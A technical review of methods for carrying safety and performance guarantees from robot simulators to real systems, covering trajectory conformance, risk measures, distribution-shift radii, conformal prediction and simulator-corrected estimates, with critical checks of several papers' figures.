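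All of this assumes inputs drawn from a known distribution. For inputs that a user or an attacker might choose, Qin and colleagues define a stricter version where ε must hold for the worst input. They estimate this ε by calibrating separately at each point of a grid of inputs and adding a Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. However, their proof bounds the distance for each input separately, not for all inputs at once. They also estimate the Lipschitz constant as a quantile of randomly sampled slopes, and this quantile may be smaller than the steepest slope.

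### Four comparisons between simulated systems

Qin and colleagues' four case studies ran entirely in simulation. In each, the second system was the same vehicle with a different controller or different controller gains, so ε measured the effect of that change.

The Dubins car, a point that moves forward and steers, had to pass through 50 target regions in turn. With the first controller, 95% of runs had a robustness value of at least 0.30. With δ₂ = 0.05, the distance ε between the two controllers' runs was 0.71, so the transferred bound was −0.41, too low to guarantee that the second controller satisfied the specification, though it did so with a margin of 0.11 in 95% of runs. More data would not have helped much, because going from 50 pairs to 3,000 lowered ε only from 0.78 to 0.71, and the remaining distance reflected a true difference between the controllers.

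The other three studies concerned an F-16 that must stay above a minimum altitude, two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, and one spacecraft approaching another. Qin and colleagues report that the transferred bounds held in all or nearly all test runs. But a bound can hold and still be negative. The risk figures for these studies show how much margin the bounds left.

### Adding risks instead of failure probabilities

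A failure probability gives a crash at full speed the same weight as a clearance one millimetre too small. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore negate the robustness value, so that higher values are worse, and bound the risk of the negated robustness. Their risk measures include the value at risk and the conditional value at risk, which is the average negated robustness of the runs beyond the value at risk. At level 0.9, this is the average over the worst 10% of runs. If it is negative, even these runs satisfy the specification on average.

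If paired runs never separate by more than Δ, then for either measure

risk(real) ≤ risk(simulated) + Δ

If the separation varies from run to run, its risk can replace Δ, provided the risk measure is subadditive, meaning the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. Qin and colleagues prove a similar result. They call the risk of the distance between trajectories the non-conformance risk, and say that two systems are at risk of being r-non-conformant if this risk exceeds r.

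The conditional value at risk is subadditive, but the value at risk is not, as Cleaveland and colleagues state in an appendix. However, Qin and colleagues list the value at risk as subadditive. Suppose 4% of simulated runs fail and, in a different 4% of pairs, the real robot strays by half a metre. Neither problem affects the value at risk at level 0.95, yet the real robot may fail in 8% of runs. Cleaveland and colleagues still add values at risk in their experiments. The union bound supports a weaker guarantee for these sums, in which two values at level 0.9 add up to a bound at level 0.8.

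The conditional values at risk for the four case studies follow, averaged over the worst 5% of runs for Dubins and the worst 1% for the others.

| Study | Risk, first system | Risk of the distance | Bound on second system | Measured risk, second system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | −0.27 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | −62.3 | 200.3 | 138.0 | −62.3 |
| CARLA | −0.31 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 0.88 |
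| Spacecraft | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Every bound is valid but positive, so none certifies the second system. This is the right outcome for CARLA, because the second controller left its lane in its worst runs. The F-16 bound is much too pessimistic, because the two versions had the same risk even though their trajectories differed by 200. Presumably the trajectories diverged where the aircraft was high above the limit, but the largest distance over a run includes harmless differences too.

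### Why stability matters

Cleaveland and colleagues also show how to calculate Δ without paired runs, if the real system obeys the model's equations and differs only in its noise. Using Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the sensor and the policy, they bound the gap step by step:

Δ(t + 1) = a Δ(t) + b

Here b is the largest new error per step, and a is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing gap. For the wheeled robot with b = 1 mm, the gap stays below 2 cm for any number of steps if a = 0.95, but if a = 1.05, the bound reaches 45 km by the end of its 300 steps.

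In practice a usually exceeds 1, because the calculation assumes that every reaction of the policy drives the two runs further apart, whereas a good policy steers them back together. A controlled system is incrementally input-to-state stable if two runs with different disturbances stay within a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances and not on time. Δ is then constant, so a long run needs no more margin than a short one. Samari and colleagues describe a similar requirement for transferring results from a finite model to a stochastic system. Every stable linear system is incrementally stable, but this has to be proved for a neural-network controller. Cleaveland and colleagues did not prove it for theirs and instead measured Δ from pairs of runs in their experiments.

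### A model race car and an underwater vehicle

The first experiment simulated an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale race car, driving through a hallway. A neural network controlled the car using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers with an idealised lidar, then tested them with a lidar that loses five of its 21 beams and with a lidar model learned from real recordings. In 50,000 runs of each controller with each lidar, all six controllers had negative risk with the idealised lidar and positive risk with the other two. The controller with the lowest risk on the idealised lidar had the second-highest risk on the learned one.

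This undercuts Cleaveland and colleagues' suggestion that the controller with the lowest risk in the model will probably do best in reality. Their theory guarantees the order of two controllers only if the controllers' risks differ by at least 2Δ. Here the conditional values at risk differed by at most 0.05, while for every controller the largest measured separation between paired runs was more than 2.5, even between the two imperfect lidar models. The bounds transferred between those two models were 11 to 21 times the measured risk, so their description, "a bit larger", is an understatement.

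The second experiment compared a simple, partly linear model of an underwater vehicle with a detailed simulation in Gazebo. Four controllers had to follow a pipeline and return within a set time whenever they left the permitted range of distances. This time the ranking by conditional value at risk was the same in both simulations. One controller's value nevertheless rose from −5.3 in the simple model to +8.8 in Gazebo. The two best controllers remained safe in Gazebo, at −4.4 and −5.5, but their transferred bounds were +13.0 and +16.2.

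Neither experiment tested a real vehicle, and an error bound calibrated in simulation can be far too small for reality. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) calibrated 90% error regions for estimates of a spacecraft's position and rotation on synthetic images. On real images, the regions needed to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to keep 90% coverage. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) points out that such a failure gives no warning, because the regions still have a plausible size and shape.

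### Comparing only the success rates

The real robot may pass a box on the left while the simulated robot passes it on the right. Both succeed, but their trajectories are far apart. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a definition of conformance that ignores this difference. Two systems conform if their probabilities of satisfying a specification differ by less than c for every specification in a chosen family, such as "reach the goal within t seconds" for all values of t.

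As t grows, a run that has satisfied the specification continues to satisfy it. The success probability as a function of t is therefore the distribution function of the arrival time, and one test can cover infinitely many specifications. The test takes the largest difference λ between the two observed distribution functions and compares it with c. For n simulated and m real runs, the confidence in the verdict is approximately

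1 − 2 exp( −2 (λ − c)² mn/(m + n) )

The runs need not be paired, and the simulated robot needs no safety margin. The real success rate is at least the simulated one minus c, so c is similar to Vincent and colleagues' shift radius α, but two-sided. Even with unlimited simulation and perfect agreement between the samples, c = 0.1 requires 185 real runs at 95% confidence, and c = 0.05 requires 738. The formula is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues keep drawing samples until it reaches the desired confidence, so the test has several opportunities to end early by chance.

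They too compared only software models. The test rejected conformance between a detailed and a simplified model of a Toyota engine and its controller after 8 to 39 samples, because the air-to-fuel ratio settled at very different speeds in the two models. Neural networks that imitated a lane-keeping controller matched its settling time if they were large enough.

Qin and colleagues object that two systems can pass such a test while behaving completely differently. The result therefore applies only to the tested family. For example, a robot that reaches its goal on time as often as its simulated counterpart may still come too close to the boxes on the way.

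### Enlarging the model to fit measured runs

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) adds disturbances to the model until it can reproduce every run measured on the real system, instead of measuring a distance and subtracting it from the margin. A linear program finds the smallest disturbance sets that suffice. An engineer then verifies the specification for every behavior of the enlarged model.

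Which specifications carry over depends on what it means for the model to "reproduce" the real system's behavior. Under reachset conformance, each measured output must lie in the set that the model can reach at that moment. This is enough to transfer a requirement such as "never touch a box". But suppose the modeled robot stays on either the left or the right for an entire run, while the real robot weaves between the two sides. The possible positions are the same at every moment, so the model is reachset-conformant, yet "never change sides" holds in the model and fails in reality. Trace conformance rules out this mismatch because it requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of measured outputs. Simulation conformance also requires the model to match the internal states, so requirements on those states carry over too.

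On a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the new runs in full. Models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 97% to 98% of them, with reachable sets that were hardly larger.

The guarantee again comes from scenario optimisation. With d adjustable disturbance sizes and n measured runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1). For recorded data from a KUKA industrial robot arm, d was 7 and n was 200, so the guaranteed coverage was about 97%, and the measured coverage was 98%.

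Each of these "runs" was a window of five samples taken 0.1 seconds apart, starting from a measured state. A 30-second task contains 60 such windows, and a 3% failure probability per window adds up to more than 1, which gives no guarantee for the whole task. Friction changes abruptly when a joint reverses direction, and over longer horizons Lützow and colleagues' bound on the resulting approximation error grew without limit in some of the models. They add that the guarantee does not hold if operating conditions change.

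### Diverging runs and changed controllers

Friction is one example of a wider difficulty. If the wheeled robot heads straight for the middle of a box, a difference of one millimetre can decide whether it turns left or right. If 10% of pairs split this way and end up half a metre apart, a sample of 59 pairs will almost certainly include at least one of them. ε then becomes 0.5 m, which is larger than any realistic margin, although the robot may be perfectly safe on both sides. Accepting a δ₂ above 10% would leave those pairs out of ε, but the proof would then count every one of them as a possible failure. Contact can cause the same problem. If a wheel catches on a strip of tape in one run and clears it in the other, the two robots go in different directions. Comparing success rates still works because it does not require individual runs to agree.

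The distance also applies only to the controller that was tested. Cleaveland and colleagues' six car controllers shared a task and training environment, but the conditional value at risk of the separation between paired runs ranged from 1.5 to 2.4. For the four underwater controllers, it ranged from 20 to 41. Retraining the wheeled robot to drive faster may double its wheel slip, in which case the old policy's 4 cm is no longer a bound. Bounding the distance for the new policy requires another 59 paired runs.

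## What if the real distribution is only known to lie within some distance of the simulated one?

A simulated run and a real run that pass a box on different sides can differ widely even when the two systems have the same distribution of runs, with half passing on each side. An engineer can therefore compare distributions instead of individual runs, assuming that the real distribution lies within some distance of the simulated one, called the shift radius, and claiming only what holds for every distribution within that radius. Vincent and colleagues' α was such a radius for the distribution of a single cost. More general distances apply to distributions of whole runs.

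### Total variation, f-divergences and Wasserstein distances

The total variation distance is the most that the probability of any one event can differ between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If it is 0.05, we can pair simulated runs with real ones so that the two runs are identical in 95% of pairs, which is the highest share any pairing can achieve.

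An f-divergence starts from the ratio r between the real and the simulated probability of each outcome. It averages f(r) over the simulated distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation uses f(r) = ½|r − 1|, the Kullback-Leibler divergence uses r ln r, and the χ² divergence uses ½(r − 1)². Take the earlier example in which 2% of simulated runs but 30% of real ones go through a narrow passage, and nothing else differs. The ratio is 15 for passages and 0.714 for open floor, so the total variation is

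0.02 × ½ × 14 + 0.98 × ½ × 0.286 = 0.28

For the same shift, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.58 and the χ² divergence is 2.0.

A Wasserstein distance measures how far we would have to move the simulated runs to turn their distribution into the real one. The usual version takes the average distance, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance takes the largest. If the real robot always drives 1 mm to the left of the simulated one, both distances are 1 mm, but the total variation distance is 1 because no real run coincides with a simulated one.

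### From 1% in simulation to 6% in reality

Failure is an event, so total variation can simply be added to the failure rate, like Vincent and colleagues' α:

p_real ≤ p_sim + total variation

If 1% of simulated runs fail and the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is at most 0.05, at most 6% of real runs fail. The bound needs no safety margin and holds for every specification. It cannot be improved without more information, since the 5% of runs that differ might all be failures. For the same reason, the bound cannot be lower than 5%, even if the robot never fails in simulation.

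A guarantee based on a Wasserstein radius requires a margin. Suppose matched simulated and real runs are 2 mm apart on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 2/40 = 5% of the pairs are more than 4 cm apart. If 1% of simulated runs have a robustness value below 0.04, at most 1% + 5% = 6% of real runs fail.

### The simulation lemma

Engineers often know more about single steps than about whole runs. The simulation lemma converts an error in the transition probabilities of one step into an error in long-run value. Here value means the expected sum of rewards between 0 and 1, where a reward t steps ahead counts with weight γ^t. In the form given in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which credits Kearns and Singh, the lemma reads

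|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation per step)

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sketches the proof. The difference in value expands into a discounted sum of one-step errors. Each error is at most proportional to the total variation at that step times the largest possible value. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) therefore comes from the number of steps at which errors occur, and the other from how long each error can affect rewards.

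With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. An average total variation of 0.001 per step allows an error of up to 19.8, and 0.005 allows up to 99, which leaves the real value almost unknown. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the original lemma is only a linear approximation for small errors, and derives a tight bound that is much lower when errors are large or horizons are long.

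If the total variation is at most η at every state, matched real and simulated runs stay identical for another step with probability at least 1 − η, so the total variation between runs of fixed length T is at most 1 − (1 − η)^T. For the wheeled robot's 300 steps, η = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.26, slightly better than the 0.30 from adding up the per-step bounds. But η = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.95, which guarantees almost nothing.

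Robots rarely achieve such small values of η. The unicycle model has no noise, so its total variation from the real robot is 1 at the first step unless the model is exactly right. Adding noise helps only a little. Suppose the simulated and real robots both have sideways noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm per step, and the real one also drifts by 0.1 mm per step. The total variation is then 0.04 for one step and 0.61 for the whole run, although the drift adds up to only 3 cm.

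### Raising the conformal quantile

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended conformal prediction to a test distribution within an f-divergence ε of the calibration distribution. Their method first asks how unlikely an event can become. If an event has probability β in simulation, its lowest possible probability in reality is

g(β) = smallest z with β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε

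For total variation this is simply β − ε, or 0 if that is negative. To claim a probability of 1 − δ in reality, the engineer must find the simulated level β at which g(β) reaches 1 − δ. For total variation that level is 1 − δ + ε, the same shift as in Vincent and colleagues' quantile bound. The last step is the usual ranking. From K simulated scores, where a high score is bad, the engineer takes as the bound the

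⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉-th smallest

With 299 simulated runs, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the bound is the 294th smallest score instead of the 285th, as it would be with ε = 0. The minimum number of runs rises from 19 to 49. Cauchois and colleagues prove their theorem for functions f that grow faster than linearly. This excludes total variation, but the proof for that case is immediate, because a new simulated score stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ + ε, and moving to the real distribution lowers that probability by at most ε.

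At ε = δ, the required level reaches 100% and the only valid bound is infinity. If the assumed radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. An engineer who assumes a radius of 0.03 when the true total variation distance is 0.08 has about 90% coverage instead of 95%.

If the χ² divergence is at most ε, a simulated failure rate p can rise in reality to at most p + √(2εp(1 − p)). In the passage example, where 0.2% of simulated runs and 1.6% of real ones fail, this bound is 9.1%, compared with 28.2% under total variation for the same shift. The χ² bound also never becomes uninformative, and about 1,640 simulated runs would support a 95% claim. But the χ² divergence is finite only if everything impossible in the simulator is also impossible in reality. A simulator without wheel slip does not meet this condition on a dusty floor.

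### A box moved by one centimetre

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, applied the method to runs still in progress. A Franka robot arm had to pick up a 3 cm box, show it to a human inspector, and put it down at a target, without moving it too fast near the inspector. After 400 time steps, a neural network predicted the remaining 516. The score was the predicted robustness value minus the actual one, so an upper bound on the score gives a lower bound on the actual robustness. The target coverage was 80%.

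Both sides of the comparison ran in the simulator Isaac Sim with the same arm controller. The box started at a random point in a 20 cm square, which was 1 cm further along each axis on the "real" side than on the "simulated" side. Zhao and colleagues left out runs in which the arm failed to grasp the box.

From 800 runs on each side, they estimated the total variation between the two score distributions as 0.051 for a method that bounds the whole specification at once and 0.076 for two methods that bound each part separately. The two squares overlap by 0.95² = 90%, so the starting positions alone have a total variation of nearly 0.10. The smaller estimates are consistent with this, because reducing a run to a score can only lower an f-divergence. Nearly a tenth of the "real" boxes started where no simulated box did, so a shift of one centimetre is enough to make the χ² and Kullback-Leibler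 divergences between the runs infinite.

Zhao and colleagues show the coverage over 50 repetitions as histograms and state that the part-by-part methods all exceeded 80%. A simpler example used an F-16's altitude, with 3 feet of random noise in calibration and 3.5 feet in the test. There, the whole-specification method reached 80% coverage only with the correction for the shift.

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, the same group (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to drone swarms. The "real" runs again came from the same simulator, with the swarm's reference speed set to 5.9 instead of 6. With a target coverage of 70% and a radius of 0.217, the whole-specification method covered 78%, 69% and 87% of 100 test runs with three different prediction networks. The 69% is well within sampling error of the target.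 The part-by-part methods covered 100% in every case, so they were more conservative than necessary.

For one drone with a target of 80%, a speed change of less than 2% gave an estimated radius of 0.172. That is 86% of the permitted failure probability of 0.2, so the method had to use the 487th smallest of 500 scores instead of the 401st. The smallest radius in either study was 0.051, which exceeds the 0.05 failure probability that a 95% guarantee permits, so none of these experiments could have supported one.

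### Where the radius comes from

Zhao and colleagues say that ε is often unknown in practice and describe it as a tuning parameter, as in robust control. They estimated it only to validate their algorithms. An engineer with 800 real runs would not need the simulated ones, since ordinary conformal prediction at 80% requires only four real runs.

Zhao and colleagues also give no confidence level for their estimate. Two samples of a continuous score almost never share a value, so the total variation distance between the raw samples is 1. They therefore smoothed each sample into a density first, and the estimate depends on how much they smoothed.

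Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius without any data from the new distribution. They search the calibration data for sizeable groups of similar inputs on which the predictions do worst, and set ε large enough to cover those groups, because future data may differ from the whole as much as such a group does. They call the method "well-motivated, but still heuristic". For the wheeled robot, it might single out the narrow passages and protect against meeting more of them. It could not find wheel slip, because none of the simulated runs include it.

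The passages change how often each situation occurs, and slip changes what happens within a situation. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises using a single f-divergence radius for both changes and treats them separately. For example, if the engineer knows that 30% of real runs involve a passage and trusts the simulated physics, reweighting the simulated failure rates gives the correct rate of 1.6%, instead of the 28.2% from total variation.

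### One hundred real runs

Suppose the engineer has 100 real runs of the wheeled robot and wants to estimate the radius from them. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of a score can be from the true one. With confidence 1 − β, the observed share of runs below any value differs from the true probability by at most

√( ln(2/β) / 2n )

For n = 100 and 95% confidence, this is 0.136. Even if the real and simulated scores agree perfectly in the sample, the engineer can only conclude that the distributions differ by at most 0.136. With a simulated failure rate of 0.2%, the transferred bound on the real failure rate is 13.8%.

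The 100 runs also bound the failure rate directly, without a simulator. If none of them failed, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 3.0%. Even with five failures, it is 10.2%.

A one-sided version of the inequality is enough for a failure bound and lowers the correction from 0.136 to 0.122. Lindemann and colleagues give the same correction for conformal guarantees that hold for one particular calibration set. Using the one-sided version hardly changes the comparison with the direct bound, because the inequality has to hold at every score, including the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest, while the direct bound concerns only the share of failures. To reach an uncertainty of 0.01, the two-sided inequality needs 18,445 real runs, and the direct bound needs 299 without a failure.

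The inequality also shows that Zhao and colleagues' estimates can establish little. With 800 runs, it leaves an uncertainty of 0.048 in each distribution, almost as large as the distance of 0.051 they estimated between the two.

### Reusing the radius

A defender of the method can reply that the engineer has to measure the radius only once, because a total variation bound on whole runs covers every specification, including ones nobody has written yet. The 3.0% applies to only one specification.

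But, as with conformance, direct checks on the recorded runs can cover many specifications. For 20 specifications at 95% joint confidence, the direct bound rises only from 3.0% to 5.8%. It would take more than 100,000 specifications, all without a failure, to raise it to 13.6%. The 0.136 also covers only one score, so specifications with different scores each need their own comparison, and the inequality does not bound the total variation between whole runs. The reply therefore works only if the radius comes from a source other than a small sample, such as physical knowledge or years of records from similar robots.

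The same radius can be reused for different controllers if it describes something the controller does not influence. The layout of the boxes, the lighting and the dust on the floor are usually fixed before the run starts. If the simulated and real distributions of these conditions are within 0.05 of each other in total variation distance, and the simulator is otherwise correct, then the simulated and real distributions of any controller's runs are also within 0.05.

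A bound on the one-step error also carries over to other policies if it holds at every state and for every command. The simulation lemma uses an average over the states and commands of one policy, so a bound on that average may fail for another policy. Suppose the total variation per step is 0.1 on a dusty strip and zero elsewhere. A policy that spends 1% of its steps on the strip has an average of 0.001. A policy that takes a short cut along the strip for 20% of its steps has an average of 0.02, and at γ = 0.99 the lemma's bound is then 396, about four times the largest possible value. A radius measured on the whole runs or scores of one controller is valid only for that controller, as is a trajectory distance.

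### Infinite for near-identical systems, zero for distant runs

Qin and colleagues reject divergences as a measure of conformance and give two examples. In the first, one system always outputs 0 and the other always outputs some small ε. The runs are never more than ε apart, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. In the second, both systems draw their output independently and uniformly from the same interval of length a. The divergence is zero, but the probability that two outputs lie within ε of each other is only 2ε/a − ε²/a². For an interval of 1 m and ε = 4 cm, that is 7.8%.

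The second example is a weak objection. Two systems with the same distribution have the same failure probability under every specification, so zero is the correct distance and the guarantee carries over without loss. The runs differ here only because of independent noise, so subtracting the distance between them would reduce the safety margin for no reason.

Trajectory distance also misses differences in how often each layout occurs. Paired runs share their layout, so they can agree perfectly even if the real robot meets narrow passages fifteen times as often as the simulated one. The table compares the measures. Its first and last cases assume that neither system has noise.

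| Difference between the systems | Distance in paired runs | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler | ∞-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot always 1 mm further left | 1 mm | 1 | infinite | 1 mm |
| None, but independent noise | size of the noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passages in 30% of runs instead of 2% | 0 | 0.28 | 0.58 | distance from open-floor runs to passage runs |

Qin and colleagues' first example is a serious problem for f-divergences. To answer it, a defender has to switch to a distance that allows small movements. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use one with two parameters. The real distribution lies within (ε, ρ) of the simulated one if some matching leaves at most a share ρ of the pairs more than ε apart. Setting ε = 0 gives total variation, and setting ρ = 0 gives the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For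 scores within (ε, ρ) of each other, the worst possible β-quantile is

(simulated quantile at level β + ρ) + ε

They prove that no smaller bound is valid for all such distributions. The bound guarantees nothing once ρ reaches 1 − β, as with total variation. Their experiments used image datasets, not robots, but *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses both this correction and the f-divergence one in a method for safe planning.

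The two approaches are therefore closely related. If systems are (ε, δ)-conformant, their actual pairs provide a suitable matching, so their distributions lie within (ε, δ) of each other. The best matching may do better than the actual pairs because it ignores independent noise, but an engineer can observe only the actual pairs. For the wheeled robot, the 59 paired runs that stayed within 4 cm give ε = 0.04 and ρ = 0.05 at 95% confidence. This takes far fewer real runs than the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality needs, because the engineer only has to bound how often one distance exceeds 4 cm.

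A difference in the mix of situations then adds to ρ. If the total variation distance between the simulated and real layouts is at most 0.02, ρ rises to 0.07. With 99% of simulated runs scoring at least 0.06, the real robot succeeds with 2 cm to spare in at least 92% of its runs, down from 94% when both systems were run on the same layouts. The 0.02 has to come from records of the places where the robot will work, because it can't be estimated from the 59 pairs.

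## How can a few paired real tests correct a biased simulator?

The 59 paired runs of the wheeled robot gave a limit on how far a real run differs from its simulated counterpart. Paired runs also show the simulator's average error, measured as the real result minus the simulated one. An engineer who wants a mean score, such as the average time to reach the goal, can add this average error to the simulator's result. The method needs no shift radius or Lipschitz constant.

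### The simulated mean plus the average difference

Let f be the simulated score on a layout and Y the real score on the same layout. The engineer makes N simulated runs and n further paired tests, all on random layouts from the mix the robot will meet, and calculates

estimate = (mean of f over the N simulated runs) + (mean of Y − f over the n pairs)

Suppose 10,000 simulated runs take 12.0 seconds on average. On 50 layouts tested both in reality and in simulation, the real robot averages 13.5 seconds and the simulated one 12.4, a difference of 1.1 seconds. Adding this difference to 12.0 gives an estimate of 13.1 seconds for the real robot. This is lower than the 13.5 seconds measured in the real runs because the simulated times show that these 50 layouts were harder than average.

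The expected value of the estimate is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]. The simulator's average cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If the simulator ignores wheel slip and makes every run 3 seconds too fast, the first term is 3 seconds too low, and the second term adds those 3 seconds back.

The quality of the simulator affects only the spread of the estimate:

variance = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

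If real and simulated times each have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, and the differences between paired times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, then 50 pairs and 10,000 simulated runs give a standard error of √(4/50 + 16/10,000), or 0.29 seconds. Fifty real runs without a simulator would give a standard error of 0.57 seconds, and it would take 196 to reach 0.29. More simulation would hardly help, because it shrinks only the second term, which is already small. The pairs turn the model error into a sampling error that only more real tests can reduce.

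A poor simulator can make the estimate worse. If real and simulated times were unrelated, the variance of their differences would be 16 + 16 = 32 and the standard error would be 0.80 seconds. When the two sets of times have the same variance, the correction helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They developed it for problems such as galaxy classification, where a few human labels correct many machine predictions.

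### How much weight the simulator deserves

A older technique, control variates, avoids the loss by multiplying every simulated score by a weight β. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to robots. For n pairs and k extra simulated runs, the estimate is the mean of Y − βf over the pairs plus the mean of βf over the extra runs. The simulator's average cancels for any fixed β, and the variance is

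Var(Y)/n − (2β/n) Cov(Y, f) + β² Var(f) (1/n + 1/k)

This is a parabola in β with its lowest point at β = (k/(k + n)) Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Inserting that value gives

variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − (k/(k + n)) ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores in a pair. The factor in brackets is never above 1, since setting β to zero returns the ordinary average of the real runs. The table shows what the formula promises if simulation is unlimited.

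| Correlation ρ | Remaining variance | Remaining interval width | Pairs needed to match 100 real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 19 |

In practice the engineer has to estimate β. *PPI++* (2023) does this for prediction-powered inference, and in its experiments the method moves from full correction towards using the real data alone as the predictions get noisier. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the best weight depends on the small set of pairs even when predictions are unlimited. For normally distributed scores and n pairs, the error from estimating β cancels the gain if ρ² is below 1/(n − 2), so the correction needs a correlation of at least 0.24 to help with 20 pairs, or 0.13 with 60.

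### A robot arm and 120 objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested SureSim, their version of prediction-powered inference, on a Franka Panda robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The extra simulations used models from a public repository.

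The first policy Badithela and colleagues tested had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. Each run scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a grasp that did not end in a correct placement. Each object's real score was the average over five starting positions, so 60 pairs represented 300 real trials. They drew 60 of the objects at random, calculated a 90% confidence interval for the mean score, and repeated this 100 times.

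The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects, adding 700 extra simulated objects reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.16 and saved over 25% of the real tests. These two results are consistent. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so reaching a width of 0.16 with real tests alone would take 60 × (0.187/0.16)², or about 82 objects, and 60 is 27% fewer than that.

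The second policy was π₀, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects. Over four starting positions the correlation was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real tests needed by over 20%. More than 500 extra simulations brought no further gain. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest position, the average real score rose to 0.98 and the correlation fell to −0.05. Because the policy almost always succeeded, the real scores had a variance of only 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, so the correction could only add noise.

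### Why the interval narrowed by 14% instead of 28%

For the first policy, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences. The square root of their ratio is 0.72, which suggests that the interval would be 28% narrower, but the measured reduction was 14%.

Part of the shortfall arises because there were only 700 extra simulations and because SureSim's calculation counts the average difference of 0.058 as part of the spread. Together, these two small effects lower the expected reduction to about 23%.

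Most of the rest probably comes from the type of interval. Badithela and colleagues use a procedure by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas whose guarantee holds for any number of tests and any distribution of scores within a known range. It places imaginary bets against each candidate value of the mean and rejects the value if the winnings grow too large. Only 60 of the 760 objects in SureSim's combined list have a real score, so SureSim multiplies each of their differences by 760/60, or 12.7. This widens the permitted range to between −13 and 14, although real scores lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bets depends on an estimate of the spread, which starts at a value proportional to the permitted range, so the bets are too small until there are enough scores to correct the estimate. An interval based on the variance alone would come closer to the 28%, but its confidence level would be approximate.

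### Driving logs and a quadruped

Luo and colleagues used a much better simulator for their driving tests, one that reconstructs recorded road scenes and replays them with the same driving policy. For intersections, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations reduced the variance of the estimated mean distance to the closest vehicle by 82.9%, giving the same variance as 807 real episodes would give without a simulator. For curved roads, 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations reduced the variance of the same estimate by 69.5%.

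With 781 extra simulations, even a perfect simulator could reduce the variance by only 781/919, or 85%. The result at intersections is close to this limit because the correlation there was 0.995. Part of this correlation probably comes from the replay, since the real and simulated episodes contain the same surrounding traffic.

The quadruped had to follow a commanded velocity for two seconds, and the score was its average tracking error. Over 200 pairs, the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.07, no more than chance could produce, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the pairs to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.62, and the variance fell by 5.7%, or by 6.0% when they trained on 40 pairs.

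They write that this reduction "would have required 38% more real-world tests" without simulation, but a 6% lower variance corresponds to only about 6% more tests. The 38% comes from their formula for the number of pairs needed at a given correlation. With a correlation of 0.62 and 400 extra simulations, 145 pairs match 200 real tests, and 200/145 is 1.38. The formula leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the network. Including them brings the total to 195 pairs, which saves about five tests.

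The 38% figure would be right if training the network used no paired tests. Luo and colleagues note that such a network can learn from other data, and in a simulated driving benchmark they trained one on other types of scene without using up any pairs. For the quadruped, it is also unclear how much the simulator contributed. The network receives the commanded velocity, so if fast commands produce large errors, it could predict the real error fairly well from the command alone.

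### Can the control-variate interval be trusted?

Badithela and colleagues chose not to use control variates as a baseline on their hardware because the resulting intervals have no guarantee for small samples. Luo and colleagues estimate the variance from the pairs and use it in Chebyshev's inequality or a normal approximation. Chebyshev's inequality holds for the true variance, but an estimate from a few pairs may be too low.

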